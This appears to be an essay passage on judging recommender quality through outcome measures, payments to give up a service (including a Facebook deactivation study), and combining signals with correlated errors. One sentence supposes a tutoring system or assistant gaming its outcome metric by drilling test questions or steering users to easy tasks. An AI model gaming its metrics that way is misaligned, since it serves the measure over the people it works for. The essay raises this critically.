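If someone uses a product for a definite purpose, the most direct evidence of its value is whether they achieved that purpose. A language learner can take a short test a month later, and a programming tool can check whether code is still in use after a year. The rain listener wants to sleep, and a watch or phone could estimate sleep from movement if the listener agreed. Outcomes can also show that an answer helped the skimmer, who may have needed only two lines of it.

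These results arrive long after the recommendation, and other things may have caused them. The learner may have passed because of an evening class. Random assignment can separate the recommendation's effect from other causes, but it needs many people and a long time. In one test described by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook removed several quality rules from some users' feeds, including those against clickbait. A month later these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everybody else. A company that judged the test after a month would have dropped the rules. Activity doesn't measure benefit, but a company waiting to see what people had learned would face the same delay.

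Outcome measures also favour whatever is easy to check. A tutoring system that gets credit for correct answers on next week's test can drill its students on those questions, and an assistant that gets credit for finished tasks can steer people towards simple ones. The measures also miss anyone who leaves before the test, and those may be the people the product served worst.

Much entertainment has no outcome beyond enjoyment. A comedy doesn't need to teach anything or make the viewer more productive, and a platform that required such results would undervalue most of what people love. The best evidence available for the value of this entertainment is the person's own judgement, which has all the weaknesses of surveys.

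### Paying people to leave

Economists often measure how much people value something by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. People may exaggerate if they think a higher demand will earn them more, so a common remedy is to draw the offer at random. Suppose a user would give up a service for $80 but demands $150. If the random offer is $100, exaggerating loses them a deal they would have liked.

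In the weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) measured how much 2,743 Facebook users would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of the users to deactivate and checked that they had. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. Their well-being improved and they became less politically polarized, but they knew less about the news.

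After the four weeks, people used Facebook less than before. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that they also asked for 14 per cent less money to stay away. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard measures may overstate how much people benefit from the service. Perhaps part of the original price reflected habit, or people hadn't known how they would feel without Facebook until they tried it.

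Asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a service forces them to make a decision, as a replaced payment card does. But a rich person may demand more than a poor one who relies on the service just as much. People may also demand payment mainly because their friends would still be using the service without them, even if they would be happy for everyone to leave. The method is too expensive for judging single videos, though it could work for a category. If people who listen to rain sounds demanded $20 to go without them for a month, that would be good evidence that they value hours of listening that an attention measure would discard.

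### Using several signals together

Every signal in the table can be wrong, but they tend to be wrong for different reasons, so it is informative when they differ. The patterns below are what one might expect from four familiar types of user.

| User | Playback | Deliberate acts | Answer the next day | Price to give it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays rain to fall asleep | Very long | Searched for it, set a timer | "Slept well" | Fairly high |
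| Slept through a series | Very long | Goes back to an earlier episode | "Missed most of it" | Says little about the missed episodes |
| Scrolled compulsively | Long | Few | "Wish I'd stopped" | High at first, lower after a break |
| Fixed a leaking tap | Two minutes | Searched for it, saved it | "It worked" | High that day, low the next week |

Playback can't distinguish the rain listener from the viewer who slept through the series, but their answers and actions can.

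Combining signals improves accuracy only if their errors differ. If n signals have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Averaging five engagement signals whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 therefore reduces the variance by only 16 per cent, while averaging two signals with uncorrelated errors halves it. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the signals share.

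When engagement signals rise and fall together, their agreement can be mistaken for evidence of quality. *Evaluating the reliability and quality of lupus nephritis educational content* compared engagement with expert ratings of videos about a kidney disease on TikTok and Bilibili. The engagement measures were strongly correlated with one another but not significantly with quality. In *The quality and reliability of short videos about depression on TikTok (Douyin)*, however, one expert score had correlations of 0.36 with likes, 0.34 with saves and 0.37 with shares. The extra effort of saving a video made no obvious difference to the correlation. Accuracy is only part of what a patient might value in such a video.

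To estimate how many people slept through the episodes it played after 1 a.m., a platform could combine a survey with a count of viewers who deliberately go back to an earlier episode when they next watch. Suppose it asks 1,000 viewers the next evening whether they saw the last episode, and 80 of the 200 who reply say yes. This suggests that 60 per cent missed it, give or take 7 percentage points for chance. But people who slept may be less likely to answer a question about an episode they don't recognize. The count of viewers who go back leaves out anyone who abandons the series, but it doesn't depend on who answers surveys. If it also comes to about 60 per cent, the estimate becomes much more credible. If only 20 per cent go back, at least one of the platform's assumptions is wrong.

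Such checks stop working if the platform trains on all the signals together, because its recommender will then select content that raises all of them, including their errors. YouTube holds back some survey answers to test its model's predictions. This measures how accurate the predictions are, but not whether high ratings still go with value after the ranking has been optimized for them for a year. To test that, a company would need at least one measure that it never used for ranking or for choosing between versions, such as an occasional survey by an outside group or a small experiment that pays people to take a break.
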